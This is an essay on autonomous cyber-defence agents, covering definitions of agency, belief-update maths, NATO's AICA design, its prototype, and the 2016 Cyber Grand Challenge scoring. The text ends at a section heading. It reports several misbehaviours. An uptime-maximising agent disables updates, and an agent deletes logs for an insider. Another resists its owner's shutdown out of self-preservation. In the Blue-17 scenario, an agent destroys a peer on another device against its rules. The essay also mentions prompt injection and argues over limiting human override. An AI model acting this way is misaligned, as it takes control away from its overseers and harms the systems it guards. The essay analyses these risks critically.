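# Autonomous agents that monitor and act on networks: how perception, action and adaptation create safety risk

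## What makes a program an autonomous agent

An autonomous network agent is software that observes computers and the traffic between them, estimates what is happening, and acts on the machines it can reach, without a person directing each step. Some agents defend networks. Others attack them on behalf of criminals, governments, or researchers who hope to find a weakness before somebody else does. Both kinds repeat much the same cycle: they act on incomplete information, observe what changed, and act again. Some agents also use experience to revise the rule they follow when choosing actions.

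Software has guarded networks unattended for decades, mostly by watching them. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes today's defensive products as largely watchers that inspect traffic and files, raise warnings and at most stop a connection or quarantine a file. Kott argues for an agent that is "a doer, not merely a watcher". The ability to act creates the safety problem. A program that can only raise warnings wastes people's time when it errs, but one that can disconnect machines and delete files may misread a signal and take a healthy payroll server offline, possibly before anyone notices.

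A host is any computer on a network, such as a laptop, a server or the controller of a pump. An alert is a notice from monitoring software that something on a host or in network traffic looks suspicious, and a false positive is an alert about harmless activity. A containment action cuts off a machine, account or connection that the defender believes an intruder controls. Privilege means the access rights that determine what a program can read, change or delete. A tool is software that performs a fixed function when a person or a preset rule calls it, whereas an autonomous agent chooses its actions towards a goal and carries them out, although this distinction is harder to maintain than it seems.

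### The word "agent"

Computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report Carl Hewitt's remark that the question embarrasses people who build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on artificial intelligence. They feared that the term would lose its meaning if it stayed undefined, so they offered a "weak notion" of an agent that most researchers could accept. Under this notion, a program is an agent if it has autonomy (it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state), social ability (it exchanges messages with other agents and possibly with people), reactivity (it responds in good time to changes around it) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal).

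Russell and Norvig use a much broader definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They count anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators as an agent. Software can do both through network packets, perceiving by receiving them and acting by sending them. They admit that even a pocket calculator fits the definition, though treating it as an agent doesn't help anyone understand it. They intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a strict test for separating agents from everything else.

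Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to distinguish agents from other programs. They pointed out that every program is an agent if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect through its actions what it will sense later. The requirements about time and later sensing do the most to separate agents from other programs. A payroll program fails both because it runs once and then lies idle until it is called again, and its output does not normally alter its next input. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the user types might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, and Franklin and Graesser accept this result. Under their definition, agency also depends on the environment,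 so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark. A program that defends a network is in about the same position when it stops receiving log data.

In *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Guarino applied this definition to cyber conflict and listed six traits of an agent. Four come from Franklin and Graesser: a tie to a particular environment, sensors and actuators, a goal, and continuity over time. Guarino added an internal model of the environment, with some measure of which conditions the agent should prefer, and the ability to learn, which includes revising that model and possibly the goals. Guarino wrote that no publicly known agent had all six traits.

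Applying these lists to some ordinary network software gives odd results. A firewall, which sits at the edge of a network and passes or blocks traffic according to programmed rules, seems to meet Franklin and Graesser's definition because it runs continuously and blocking a connection changes the traffic that arrives next. It fails Wooldridge and Jennings's definition because it never takes the initiative. A far more capable defensive program that exchanged no messages with anyone would also fail their definition, because it would lack social ability. Neither result helps much in judging how dangerous the software is. It is more useful to ask how much people decided beforehand and how much they left the running program to decide.

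### Control applied in advance

Tim McFarland, who studies the law of autonomous military technology, focuses on what makes a program autonomous in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). He starts from the fact that computers execute stored instructions, many of which have the form "if X happens, do A, otherwise do B". McFarland argues that a programmer decided in advance when the program would do A or B, even though the program appears to choose when X is a network event and no operator has typed anything. He argues that the same is true of software that adjusts its own rules, because its developers intended a higher-level procedure to generate the lower-level rules. On this view, autonomy is a form of control that people apply before an operation instead of during it.

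The Stuxnet worm came to light in 2010 inside an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In their introduction, Liivoja and Väljataga call it an autonomous cyber capability because, once inside, it manipulated data without real-time instructions from its creators. But Guarino wrote that even the most advanced cyber weapons seen in use still had rigid programming and targeting. On McFarland's account, both descriptions can be true of Stuxnet. Its makers expected no internet connection at the plant, so they put all their control into the code.

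McFarland declines to draw a line where autonomy begins, but he observes that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot reasonably foresee the exact steps it will take to complete its task. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist who wrote the next chapter in the same book, replies that this covers nearly all non-trivial automated software, because almost every such program contains bugs and nobody can predict all the data it will receive. Tammet is right that unpredictability alone does not make a program an agent. Its designers must also have accepted that unpredictability on purpose, because they wanted the program to handle situations they could not list.

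McFarland's argument is useful to lawyers, who need to trace an outcome back to a person, but it is incomplete for safety purposes. People who set controls in advance can only control what they foresee, and an engineer who intends a program to learn does not necessarily intend everything it learns. McFarland acknowledges that the operator of adaptive software may not know precisely which rules the software is following at a given moment.

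### The loop in notation

Suppose that at two in the morning a workstation in an accounts department contacts a server that no machine in the organisation has contacted before. Malicious software may be calling its operator for instructions. A new program may be fetching an update. A defender has to do something, even if the something is to wait, and its situation at each time step *t* has these parts:

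- **sₜ**, the hidden state: which hosts an intruder really controls, and what the intruder can reach from them.
- **oₜ**, the observation: the alerts, logs and traffic records that arrive at this step.
- **bₜ**, the belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- **aₜ = π(bₜ)**, the action, which the policy π picks. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns observations into actions, here by way of the belief.
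- **sₜ₊₁**, the new state, which depends on the old one, on the agent's action and on what the intruder did meanwhile.
- **π → π′**, an update to the policy in the light of results. Some agents never perform this step.

The whole cycle is called the perceive-act-adapt loop. Without adaptation, it is a standard mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only some signs of the state, and some of those signs may be false.

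Network defence fits the description closely. *DeepStage* (2026) notes that long intrusions are stealthy and proceed in stages, so logs and alerts reveal them only in part, and a model that assumes full sight of the network fails. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the defender receives late, partial observations of an intrusion's consequences and never sees the attacker's location or plan. According to Russell and Norvig, an agent that reacts only to its latest observation can choose well only if that observation contains everything relevant. Otherwise it needs some memory of what it has seen and a model of how the world changes, or it may repeat a useless action forever.

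*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), on the control systems of industrial plants, defines the belief as bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations and actions. The agent revises it at every step by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Ω(oₜ₊₁ | s′, aₜ) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum on the right predicts which state the network is probably in now, given the old belief and the last action. The factor Ω corrects this prediction by weighting each possible state by how likely the new observation would be in that state. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

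In an invented example, an intruder controls 1 workstation in 100, and the "unknown server" alert fires for 90% of those and for 5% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 workstations, 9 of the 10 bad ones raise the alert, and so do about 50 of the 990 good ones. After an alert, the rule therefore gives a belief of about 15% that an intruder controls this workstation. Although the detector is fairly good, the alert is probably a false positive because healthy machines are so much more common. If a second detector with the same error rates also fires, the belief rises to about 77%, provided that the two detectors' errors are independent. *ADAPTD* (2026), whose defender sees alerts and then changes firewall rules, makes a similar assumption to keep its calculation manageable.

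An agent's choice of action depends on the penalties it is given as well as on its beliefs. *Tractable Defense against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networked Settings* (2026) gives the defender a penalty of one unit per time step for each compromised computer and a penalty of *c* for each computer it cleans. Suppose that each future step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, the infection persists without spreading, and cleaning works permanently. Leaving the workstation alone then has an expected penalty of 0.15 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or about 1.5 units. If *c* is 1, the policy should clean the machine at once, even though there is an 85% chance that it is healthy. If *c* is 2, the policy should wait and look for more evidence, although the case for cleaning is stronger if the infection can spread. An agent that interrupts healthy machines may therefore be acting correctly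 under the penalties someone chose for it. *ADAPTD* addresses the same trade-off with a fixed budget that limits how much the defender may block at once, to protect normal business.

Real agents seldom do this arithmetic exactly, because there are too many possible states. If each host is either clean or compromised, 30 hosts allow more than a billion states. The defender in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) receives a row of numbers for every host, including alert counts and whether the host is available, and carries forward a compressed, learned summary instead of a probability for every possible state.

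### One connection, four mechanisms

Very different kinds of software could handle the two-o'clock connection. A firewall handles it in one step, perhaps with a rule that blocks every outgoing connection to an address that isn't on an approved list. The address is the only observation, and the rule involves no belief. An administrator chose the action, perhaps a year earlier, with no particular workstation in mind. After blocking the connection, the firewall does nothing about any malware on the machine.

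A scripted response involves more steps. The connection raises an alert, which starts a script that looks up the server in a list of known malicious addresses. The script then checks whether the workstation has raised other alerts that day, and isolates the workstation if both checks come back positive. The engineer fixed every branch and threshold when writing the script, but the outcome depends on facts that nobody knew then. McFarland treats some intrusion prevention systems as the same kind of step beyond the ordinary firewall, since they can judge whether traffic is malicious, reconfigure a firewall and repair damage on their own. Hammar (2024) argues in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that the weakness of rule-based response is its dependence on experts to configure the rules, which is inefficient and prone to error.

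A learned defender's actions depend on its design, its training and what it observes while running. Engineers decide what it can observe, which actions it can take and what earns a score, called reward. They then train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a high reward, usually on a simulated network. No engineer writes a rule such as "isolate an accounts workstation after one odd connection and two failed logins", though training may produce one through millions of numerical adjustments. During operation, the trained policy combines each new observation with what it has retained from earlier alerts and selects an action from its list.

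A language-model agent leaves even more to be decided while it runs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes it as a large language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning, and able to pursue objectives that its users have specified only loosely. The operator may have written only "investigate alerts and contain confirmed intrusions." The model reads the alert, requests the workstation's recent logs, looks up who registered the server, finds that a colleague installed accounting software that afternoon, and either closes the case or calls the function that isolates the machine. No one specified that sequence beforehand or defined "confirmed." The developer had trained the model for general purposes, not for this network, and the operator chose the wording, the connected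 tools and the privileges. The model produced the plan step by step during the night, partly from text it found along the way. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that text.

The progression from the firewall to the language model has no sharp border. Each successive mechanism leaves more choices to be made during an event rather than before it. McFarland reaches the same conclusion and rejects the common division of systems into separate "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" classes. A single system can also have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. For example, it may be free to search for suspicious machines but need permission to disconnect one.

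### Two kinds of adaptation

An agent can "adapt" in two different senses. It can change its plan within a task. If the command to isolate the workstation fails, for example, it can try blocking the machine's network port, note the result and continue. This changes the agent's belief and memory but not its policy π. Further training on the results of its actions can also change the policy from π to π′, so that the same evidence may later lead to a different action.

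Russell and Norvig separate a learning agent's "performance element", which selects actions, from its "learning element", which modifies the performance element using feedback from a critic that measures results against a fixed standard. They insist that the standard stay outside the agent so that the agent cannot adjust it to suit its own behaviour. Kott likewise separates the function that adjusts a plan during execution from the one that learns from experience. *FOE-Dreamer* is a recent example of learning from experience. It collects episodes of real interaction on a test network, uses them to fit a model of the network and of the attacker's recent behaviour, and then improves the defender's policy by training it inside that model. It comes close to having all six traits on Guarino's list, at least on a testbed.

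Many deployed agents respond to what they observe without updating their policy. A language-model agent can seem to learn on the job while its model's parameters stay fixed, and unless it saves notes, it carries nothing from one task to the next. Whether the policy changes matters to anyone who has to vouch for the system. A frozen policy is the same one the testers examined, although it may meet situations they never tried. If training continues after deployment, the earlier tests were of a policy that is no longer running. Memory that persists between tasks makes the distinction less clear, because an agent that consults its old notes can behave differently under the same policy.

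### People in and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before the agent carries it out, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can step in. McFarland describes finer gradations: the software may list options for a person to pick from, recommend one, begin an action that a person can still override, or finish the job with or without reporting afterwards. The level of human control can also change during an operation, as when an agent that normally works alone refers an unexpected problem to its operator.

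Waiting for a person to approve an action can give an intruder time to move to other hosts. Letting the agent act while a person watches is faster, but it protects the network only if that person notices a mistake and can still undo it. Disconnecting a workstation for ten minutes is easy to reverse, but deleting its files may not be, so it makes little sense to apply the same level of oversight to everything an agent can do.

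### How each part can fail

Observation fails when an intruder who controls a host switches off the program that reports on it, and the agent treats the missing reports as a sign that the host is healthy. The agent's belief becomes inaccurate when it treats related evidence as independent. If one faulty detection rule produces both alerts in the example above, the agent's belief rises from 1% to 77% because of a single error.

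A policy can follow its stated goal and still defeat the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. In their example of a bad action, an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply a patch and also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because it has broad rights to write files.

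The agent's action may also cause new problems in the state that follows. If a defender isolates the server that translates names into addresses for a whole office, dozens of hosts will start to behave strangely, and a defender that mistakes this for a spreading attack will isolate them too. Finally, the agent can learn the wrong thing when its policy is updated. If an intruder keeps quiet for long enough while the agent is collecting experience, the agent may learn to treat the intruder's presence as normal.

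## NATO's design for a defending agent

In 2016 NATO set up a research group to design software that would fight malicious programs inside military computers, mostly without human help. The group named it the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe the parts the agent needs and the information that passes between them. They hoped a shared plan would let agents from different NATO countries work together. They knew of no existing agent with the abilities they wanted. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, judged that AI could not yet support an agent that operated intelligently in such a complex environment.

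The group limited the problem to a single vehicle, ship or drone with malware already on board. The agent would find the malware and then delete, quarantine or disable it. The group did not expect it to keep intruders out in most cases. Development was expected to take eight or nine years. After about two years, a prototype would produce repair plans to be compared with those of experienced human defenders. Three years later, it would recover from a major change in the malware's behaviour after only a few attempts. By the end, several agents would work together to solve a problem that none could solve alone.

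### Why the designers want it to act alone

In a conventional defence, sensors on each machine send data to a central site, where analysts look for malware and send back instructions. On a battlefield, this connection may be unavailable because the enemy is jamming the radio or the unit is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Kott adds that sophisticated malware may cut or falsify the machine's link to its monitoring centre as one of its first actions. A falsified link may be worse than a cut one, because the analysts see a healthy machine and have no reason to investigate.

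Experts are also scarce. A vehicle's crew has neither the training nor the time to hunt malware, and a drone has no crew. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, expected connected devices on the battlefield to far outnumber the people available to look after them. They quoted a forecast of 200 billion connected consumer devices by 2020. The real number was far lower, but their argument requires only that there be more devices than experts can watch.

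The last reason is speed. A criminal who takes control of a car on a motorway can kill its passengers before a response team has met, so Kott wants an onboard defender that can respond within seconds or less.

These reasons apply to some machines much more than to others. An office server usually has a working connection and administrators who can reach it. A shortage of experts is a good reason to automate their routine work, but it is not by itself a reason to let software delete files without asking. The case for autonomy is strongest for a vehicle that is out of contact, but then nobody can stop the agent if it makes a mistake. Kott would keep the remote centre. The agent would take over when the centre could not respond in time, under an agreed procedure for handing control back and forth.

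### The five functions

Kott and colleagues give the example of a parked vehicle that catches malware from its maintenance equipment. After the crew unplugs the equipment, the malware begins probing the vehicle's other computers for the system that carries orders and reports.

**Sensing and world-state identification.** The agent collects data about the vehicle's computers and its own condition, converts the data to a standard form, and compares it with stored patterns. For example, if a computer suddenly probes its neighbours, this matches a pattern of trouble, which the agent passes to the planner.

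**Planning and action selection.** The planner searches a list of possible responses for ones that could solve the problem and passes them to a selector. The selector ranks them by cost, speed and risk, and checks them against the agent's goals and the machine's technical limits. It removes steps that don't fit, adds precautions, and produces a plan ready to run. When there is no time for this, Kott would let the agent fall back on simple rules that link a condition to an action. The planner can request more information about the situation, but it works from the identified pattern, not the raw data. If the agent misidentifies a software update as an intrusion, the planner will look for the best way to counter the update.

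**Collaboration and negotiation.** When the agent cannot reach a satisfactory answer alone, it can consult other agents, a command centre or a human operator and try to agree on a conclusion. It can also warn them. In the vehicle, agents in two systems raise the alarm before the malware reaches the radio, so the radio's agent makes the radio reject any change to its settings made without special privileges. Kott and colleagues left the details of negotiation to later research.

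**Action execution.** The agent carries out the plan's steps in order and records whether each one succeeded. It also checks its environment for changes, because a command can succeed and still do damage. If either check reveals a problem, the agent adjusts how it carries out the plan or asks for a new one. The group did not study how an agent should rewrite a plan halfway through, although a defender may need to do so when its first step breaks something.

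The agent learns by storing its experience as episodes, each made up of actions, observations and a value for the result. In one example, the agent finds an unexpected file, deletes it and confirms that it has gone, but still sees traffic to the enemy's controller. The episode gets a value of −0.09. Later, the agent can search its memory for an episode that began like the present one and ended well. If it needs a value of at least 0.75, and its last two actions match the start of an episode valued at 0.83, it carries out the remaining actions from that episode.

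To set the values, Kott and colleagues sketch a method in which experts give each kind of observation a number for how strongly it indicates enemy activity, and the agent adds these numbers up as a penalty. They say the method is not really workable, and it shows how easily specification gaming can arise. Because the penalty counts only signs of the enemy, an agent could reduce it by wrecking the navigation system along with the malware, or by switching off its own sensors.

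The group also considered how much an agent should learn during a mission. It could learn nothing, record its experience for later study, or change its policy and even its goals as it went along. Because training changes an agent, the group wanted new ways to certify it afterwards. The group left open whether an agent should ever be able to alter its own goals. An agent that could do so would lose the fixed outside standard that Russell and Norvig require for a learning agent.

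### Twenty-eight seconds with Blue-17

De Lucia and colleagues wrote a short scenario to show how an agent might work. The times in it are illustrative, not measured. Blue-17 guards one device, such as a phone, and Blue-19 and Blue-23 guard neighbouring ones. A command node called Blue-C2 coordinates all three. Red-35 is enemy malware.

| Elapsed time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Blue-17 starts monitoring traffic and logs |
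| 0.1 s | Red-35 gets onto the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 s | Red-35 becomes active, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 s | Blue-17 contacts Blue-C2 for instructions |
| 3 s | With no answer, Blue-17 contacts Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 s | Both receive the message |
| 10 s | Blue-17 stops waiting and chooses another course |
| 12 s | Blue-17 blocks or diverts Red-35's communications |
| 23 s | A reply from Blue-23 arrives, and Blue-17 finds it invalid |
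| 28 s | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23 |
| 28.3 s | Blue-17 copies itself onto Blue-23's device |

Blue-17 waits nearly ten seconds for advice before acting alone. It isn't confident that Red-35 is malware, so it moves Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy system where a defender can watch an intruder safely. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because little is lost if the suspicion is wrong.

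Blue-17's treatment of Blue-23 is harder to justify. The digital signature on Blue-23's reply, a code that shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, fails the check. An enemy may have taken over Blue-23, but interference may also have damaged the message, or one of the devices may have a faulty key. Blue-17 disables Blue-23, another defending agent, five seconds later without asking for the message again or trying Blue-C2 a second time.

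Blue-17 also breaks one of the group's own rules by removing software from a different device. Kott and colleagues allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, yet they reprint this scenario as an appendix to their design.

De Lucia and colleagues warn that false positives could block essential messages on a battlefield. They write that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident in both its detection and its response. As an alternative, they describe an agent that refers cases of low or moderate confidence to a human analyst and waits for instructions. Blue-17's first decision seems to be such a case, but nobody was answering.

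They also worry that Blue-17 might learn that asking Blue-C2 is generally fruitless. Judged by results alone, that lesson would be correct, because in this scenario the request took almost three seconds and achieved nothing. An agent that learns from outcomes will tend to drop any habit that takes time and rarely helps. If its owners want it to keep asking, they will have to make asking a rule that learning cannot change.

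### What the prototype did

An international working group built the first AICA prototype in 2021 to demonstrate it to NATO's communications agency. Benjamin Blakely and three colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory describe it in a chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (Kott, 2023). The prototype ran on a small simulated network with an attacker, a web server, a honeypot and an ordinary intrusion detector.

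A person started the attack by hand. The attacking machine scanned the web server to find out which services it offered, and the intrusion detector raised an alert. The agent read the alert and looked up the permitted responses. The only one was to send the attacker's traffic to the honeypot. The agent checked that its rules allowed this, then told the web server to redirect traffic from the attacker's address for five minutes.

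The demonstration showed that the parts could pass information to each other and produce an action, but it did not show an agent making a difficult choice. A separate, off-the-shelf program did the detecting, and fixed rules approved every response except those that would cut the prototype's own internal communications. The learning function was an empty placeholder, and the agent did not work with any other agent. In the terms of the previous section, this was a scripted response running inside a framework for an autonomous agent. Blakely and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a long way from a full AICA. The prototype had not reached the first milestone on NATO's roadmap, because it had no plans of its own to compare with those of human defenders.

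Researchers then tested a prototype at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn. *Evaluation of an autonomous intelligent cyberdefense agent at NATO cyber coalition exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes how three of the six teams, chosen at random, received the agent. The researchers judged its value from the teams' own reports and from how long their systems stayed up. The teams' tasks included monitoring a simulated local power grid and hindering the other teams. According to Argonne, every team kept its grid online, which makes the agent's contribution hard to see. With only three teams in each group, only a very large effect would have stood out from ordinary differences in skill.

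### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

AICA's designers, Kott and colleagues, write that nobody can guarantee that its actions will preserve the data and functions of a friendly computer, and that it may "break" the machine, disable important software or delete important files. Kott later compared AICA to "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". A chapter on risk in Kott's book describes a hypothetical agent that responds to an attack on an oil refinery by disabling a critical control system, which causes an explosion that kills people living nearby.

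They answer that users must weigh this danger against what users would lose if the agent did nothing. Kott admits that this is "not fully comforting". Cleaning a computer carried a known penalty for the defender in the previous section, but here the harm is uncertain because the cleaning itself may go wrong.

The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose there is a 30% chance that malware controls a parked vehicle's computer, and that malware left alone causes a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 100 = 30 units. Suppose also that the agent's clean-up removes the malware four times in five, but breaks the computer one time in ten, whether or not any malware was there, at a cost of 60 units. The expected loss from acting is then:

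(0.3 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.1 × 60) = 6 + 6 = 12 units

With a 30% chance of malware in the parked vehicle, the agent should act. If the chance were only 5%, it should wait, because waiting would have an expected loss of 5 units and acting 7. The expected losses are equal at 7.5%. On a motorway, a broken computer may cause a crash and a loss of 600 units. With the same 30% chance of malware, acting there has an expected loss of 66 units against 30 for waiting, so the agent should wait.

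Kott and colleagues compare the risk of acting with "the death or destruction caused by the enemy". That loss should be weighted by the probability that the attack is real and the probability that the agent's response would stop it. Leaving out these probabilities makes action look better than it is, especially when false positives are common. The comparison also requires numbers that hardly anyone has. According to the risk chapter, nobody appears to have collected labelled records yet of what such agents do and the harm that results.

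### The argument against stepping in

Kott, who developed this line of argument with Ligo and Linkov, thinks that a person who supervises the agent in real time and intervenes when it goes wrong is more likely to hurt than to help.

Kott uses the analogy of a self-driving car that begins to avoid a pedestrian. Kott thinks the passenger probably shouldn't grab the wheel, having driven less since buying the car and being unlikely to be as alert as the system. The risk chapter adds that a person who takes over partway through may ruin a manoeuvre that was about to work. Kott considers cyber defence an even worse setting for human intervention. Cars are designed for human drivers, but networks produce far more information than a person can follow, and events on them may be over in a fraction of a second.

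Kott would have people control the agent before and after it acts instead. Designers set its goals, choose its training data and test its behaviour. Once it is running, supervisors study what it has done and adjust its goals and constraints, or give it new examples to learn from, without taking it offline. The risk chapter also proposes fixed rules that override what the agent has learned. For instance, an agent might learn to shut down an oil pipeline after any unauthorised access, but a rule could cancel the shutdown if a town depended on that pipeline for heating on a cold day. Other suggestions include penalising harm during training, simulating an action before taking it, and having a second agent watch the first.

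These are good measures, and most would be worth having even with a person on the loop, but they may not be able to replace that person. Somebody has to think of heating before they can write a rule about it. The risk chapter acknowledges that no rule can prevent an outcome nobody knew was possible, and that training on past attacks does not prepare an agent for a new kind. Later review can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it can't restore deleted data that has no backup.

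In its car analogy, the risk chapter advises the driver not to interfere as long as the car's probability of error is low enough. A manufacturer can try to estimate that probability on test tracks and public roads. AICA has no comparable record, so the analogy assumes a competence that AICA's developers still have to demonstrate.

The example also leaves about a second for the decision. Some attacks are that fast, but others unfold over days, and a decision to wipe a server can often wait for a phone call. Even Blue-17 waits ten seconds. In the parked-vehicle example, suppose a person who is never wrong takes a minute to decide, and the malware does some damage in that minute even if the agent then removes it. Asking that person is better than acting at once as long as the damage during the delay stays below 17.5 units, because the person prevents a risky clean-up when the machine is healthy.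 Real people make mistakes, and those who supervise automation often miss its errors, so the true limit would be lower, though seldom zero.

Taking direct control is only one way to intervene. A supervisor can also tell the agent to stop, forbid a particular action, or undo it afterwards. None of these requires the supervisor to plan better than the agent. For example, an administrator may know, when the agent does not, that colleagues are testing a server tonight, and can act on that without understanding every packet on the network. Stopping the agent can also do harm, particularly if it leaves a repair half finished, but designers can plan safe stopping points in advance.

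Kott's conclusion therefore seems right for a well-tested agent facing a fast attack on a machine that nobody can reach. It is much weaker for slow attacks or irreversible actions, and it is supported by analogy, without an experiment that compares outcomes with and without intervention. Kott allows some exceptions, since an agent may need to contact a human controller, enter a safe mode or even destroy itself for safety. The risk chapter's main recommendation also sounds more certain than it is, because the chapter says it is not entirely clear when, if ever, people should override the agent.

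### An agent that hides from its enemy

Malware designed to counter a defending agent will try to destroy it. Kott and colleagues therefore require AICA to stay hidden, resist compromise and preserve itself. They also require that a human controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent when circumstances permit, and that the agent report data the controller can use to judge whether it is still trustworthy.

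These requirements conflict because the enemy may be monitoring the same computer as the owner. Malware might notice any report the agent sends. But to the owner, an agent that stays silent to remain hidden looks the same as one that has crashed or come under enemy control. The owner may not learn which it was until the agent reports again, and even then the report may be false.

Stopping the agent raises the same difficulty. Its owner needs a command that reliably shuts it down, but an enemy could disable the defence by forging that command. An agent that checks orders too strictly may reject a genuine one, especially if it has evidence that the enemy controls the link. Self-preservation makes this error more dangerous, because the agent may then treat its owner's attempts to remove it as an attack.

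A valid cryptographic signature can show that an order came from the owner's key, but not that an authorized person used the key, and it can't get an order through a jammed channel. Special hardware can check the agent's software when the computer starts, but Kott and colleagues point out that this check does not protect against an attack while the software is running. Their questions for future research include how and why to overrule an agent's goals and how the agent should fail safely. Those questions concern the owner's last means of control, so they need answers before anyone gives such an agent permission to delete things.

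An agent's privileges also become more dangerous if an enemy captures it. Shouhuai Xu, who wrote the chapter on development challenges in Kott's book, calls the power to remove malware automatically a "double-edged sword", because malware that gains this power can use it to remove legitimate programs, including the defending agents.

### Welchia and the "good virus"

AICA can also copy itself to other computers, as Blue-17 does. This revives an old dispute about whether anyone should release a "good virus", a program that spreads by itself to do something useful.

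The best-known warning comes from August 2003. A worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and someone released a second worm, Welchia, that entered through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's fix for the flaw, and restarted the computer. Its author apparently meant to help, but Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged entire networks. It also changed and restarted computers without their owners' consent.

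Kott and colleagues reply that AICA is not a virus. It copies itself only under exceptional conditions that its designers have specified, and only between friendly computers that have agreed to accept it. They add that AICA is for military use, where the usual objections to good viruses do not apply because the alternative may be death or destruction.

The point about consent is good and separates AICA from Welchia. The military point is weaker, because Welchia disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and a congested network is at least as much of a problem for a navy as for a bank. Kott's later overview repeats the point about consent but illustrates AICA with self-driving cars and industrial robots, and the military exemption would not cover those uses.

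Consent also doesn't prevent the kind of harm that Welchia did, because its traffic would have clogged those networks even if every owner had welcomed it. Suppose a software fault makes Blue-17 reject valid signatures. It would judge Blue-23 compromised and replace it with a copy of itself. If the copy had the same fault, it would then misjudge its own neighbours. All of this would happen on friendly computers that had agreed in advance to accept the agent.

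De Lucia and colleagues mention the Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet as software that spread further than intended, and they propose limits on how agents spread. An agent that detects it is outside its own network would have to delete itself. A certain number of other computers might also have to approve each new copy. This approval step could stop a single faulty agent, but only if the other computers can answer, and Blue-17 acted alone because its messages were going unanswered.

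## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016: machines defending live services

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, the same year that NATO set up its group. Seven machines competed, with no human help allowed, in a form of capture the flag, a game in which hacking teams defend their own copies of running programs and break into their rivals' copies. DARPA (2016) wanted systems that would find and repair flaws before an attacker could use them. The organisers published what every machine did and scored in every round. The record covers only one day and very simple software, but it is the kind of record of actions and harm that Kott's risk chapter describes as missing.

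### What each machine could see and do

Each team loaded its system onto 64 servers and could not intervene after that. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, lists 96 rounds in just over nine hours. Some accounts say 95 because the first round was number 0. The organisers introduced 82 services over the day and usually ran 15 at a time. Each service was a small program that answered requests over the network and contained at least one flaw planted by its author. The teams' systems received the services in compiled form, without source code.

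A machine could submit a repaired copy of a service, a filter for its network traffic, or an attack on a rival's copy. All submissions went to DARPA, which ran the services and decided whether each attack had worked.

According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the machines received most of the network traffic, the results of their own attacks, every rival's repaired programs, and measurements of how their own repairs affected speed and function. Team Shellphish, a group from the University of California at Santa Barbara, built the machine called Mechanical Phish. The team found that the machines had only partial observability of what mattered most for defense, because they could not easily tell when a rival had broken into one of their services. A crash might come from a successful attack or a failed one, and replaying the traffic did not reliably show which.

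### How the score worked

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they designed. Each service earned its machine a separate score in each round, and the scores added up over the day:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for how well the service still did its job and one for how much extra time, memory and file space it used.
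- **Security** was 2 if no rival broke into the service in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine itself broke into, so it ran from 1 to 2.

A perfect round was worth 400 points. A machine that left a service untouched got 200, or 100 if a rival broke in.

When a team repaired a program, the program's availability score fell to 0 for one round while DARPA installed the new copy and let rivals inspect it. After that, the team lost points if the repaired program ran too slowly. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* defines time overhead as the new program's processor time divided by the old one's, minus one, so a program that needs 1.1 seconds for work that took 1 second has an overhead of 10%. In the final, the first 5% of overhead carried no penalty. DARPA kept the penalty beyond that secret so that teams could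 not tune their systems to it.

### When a repair scores worse than the flaw

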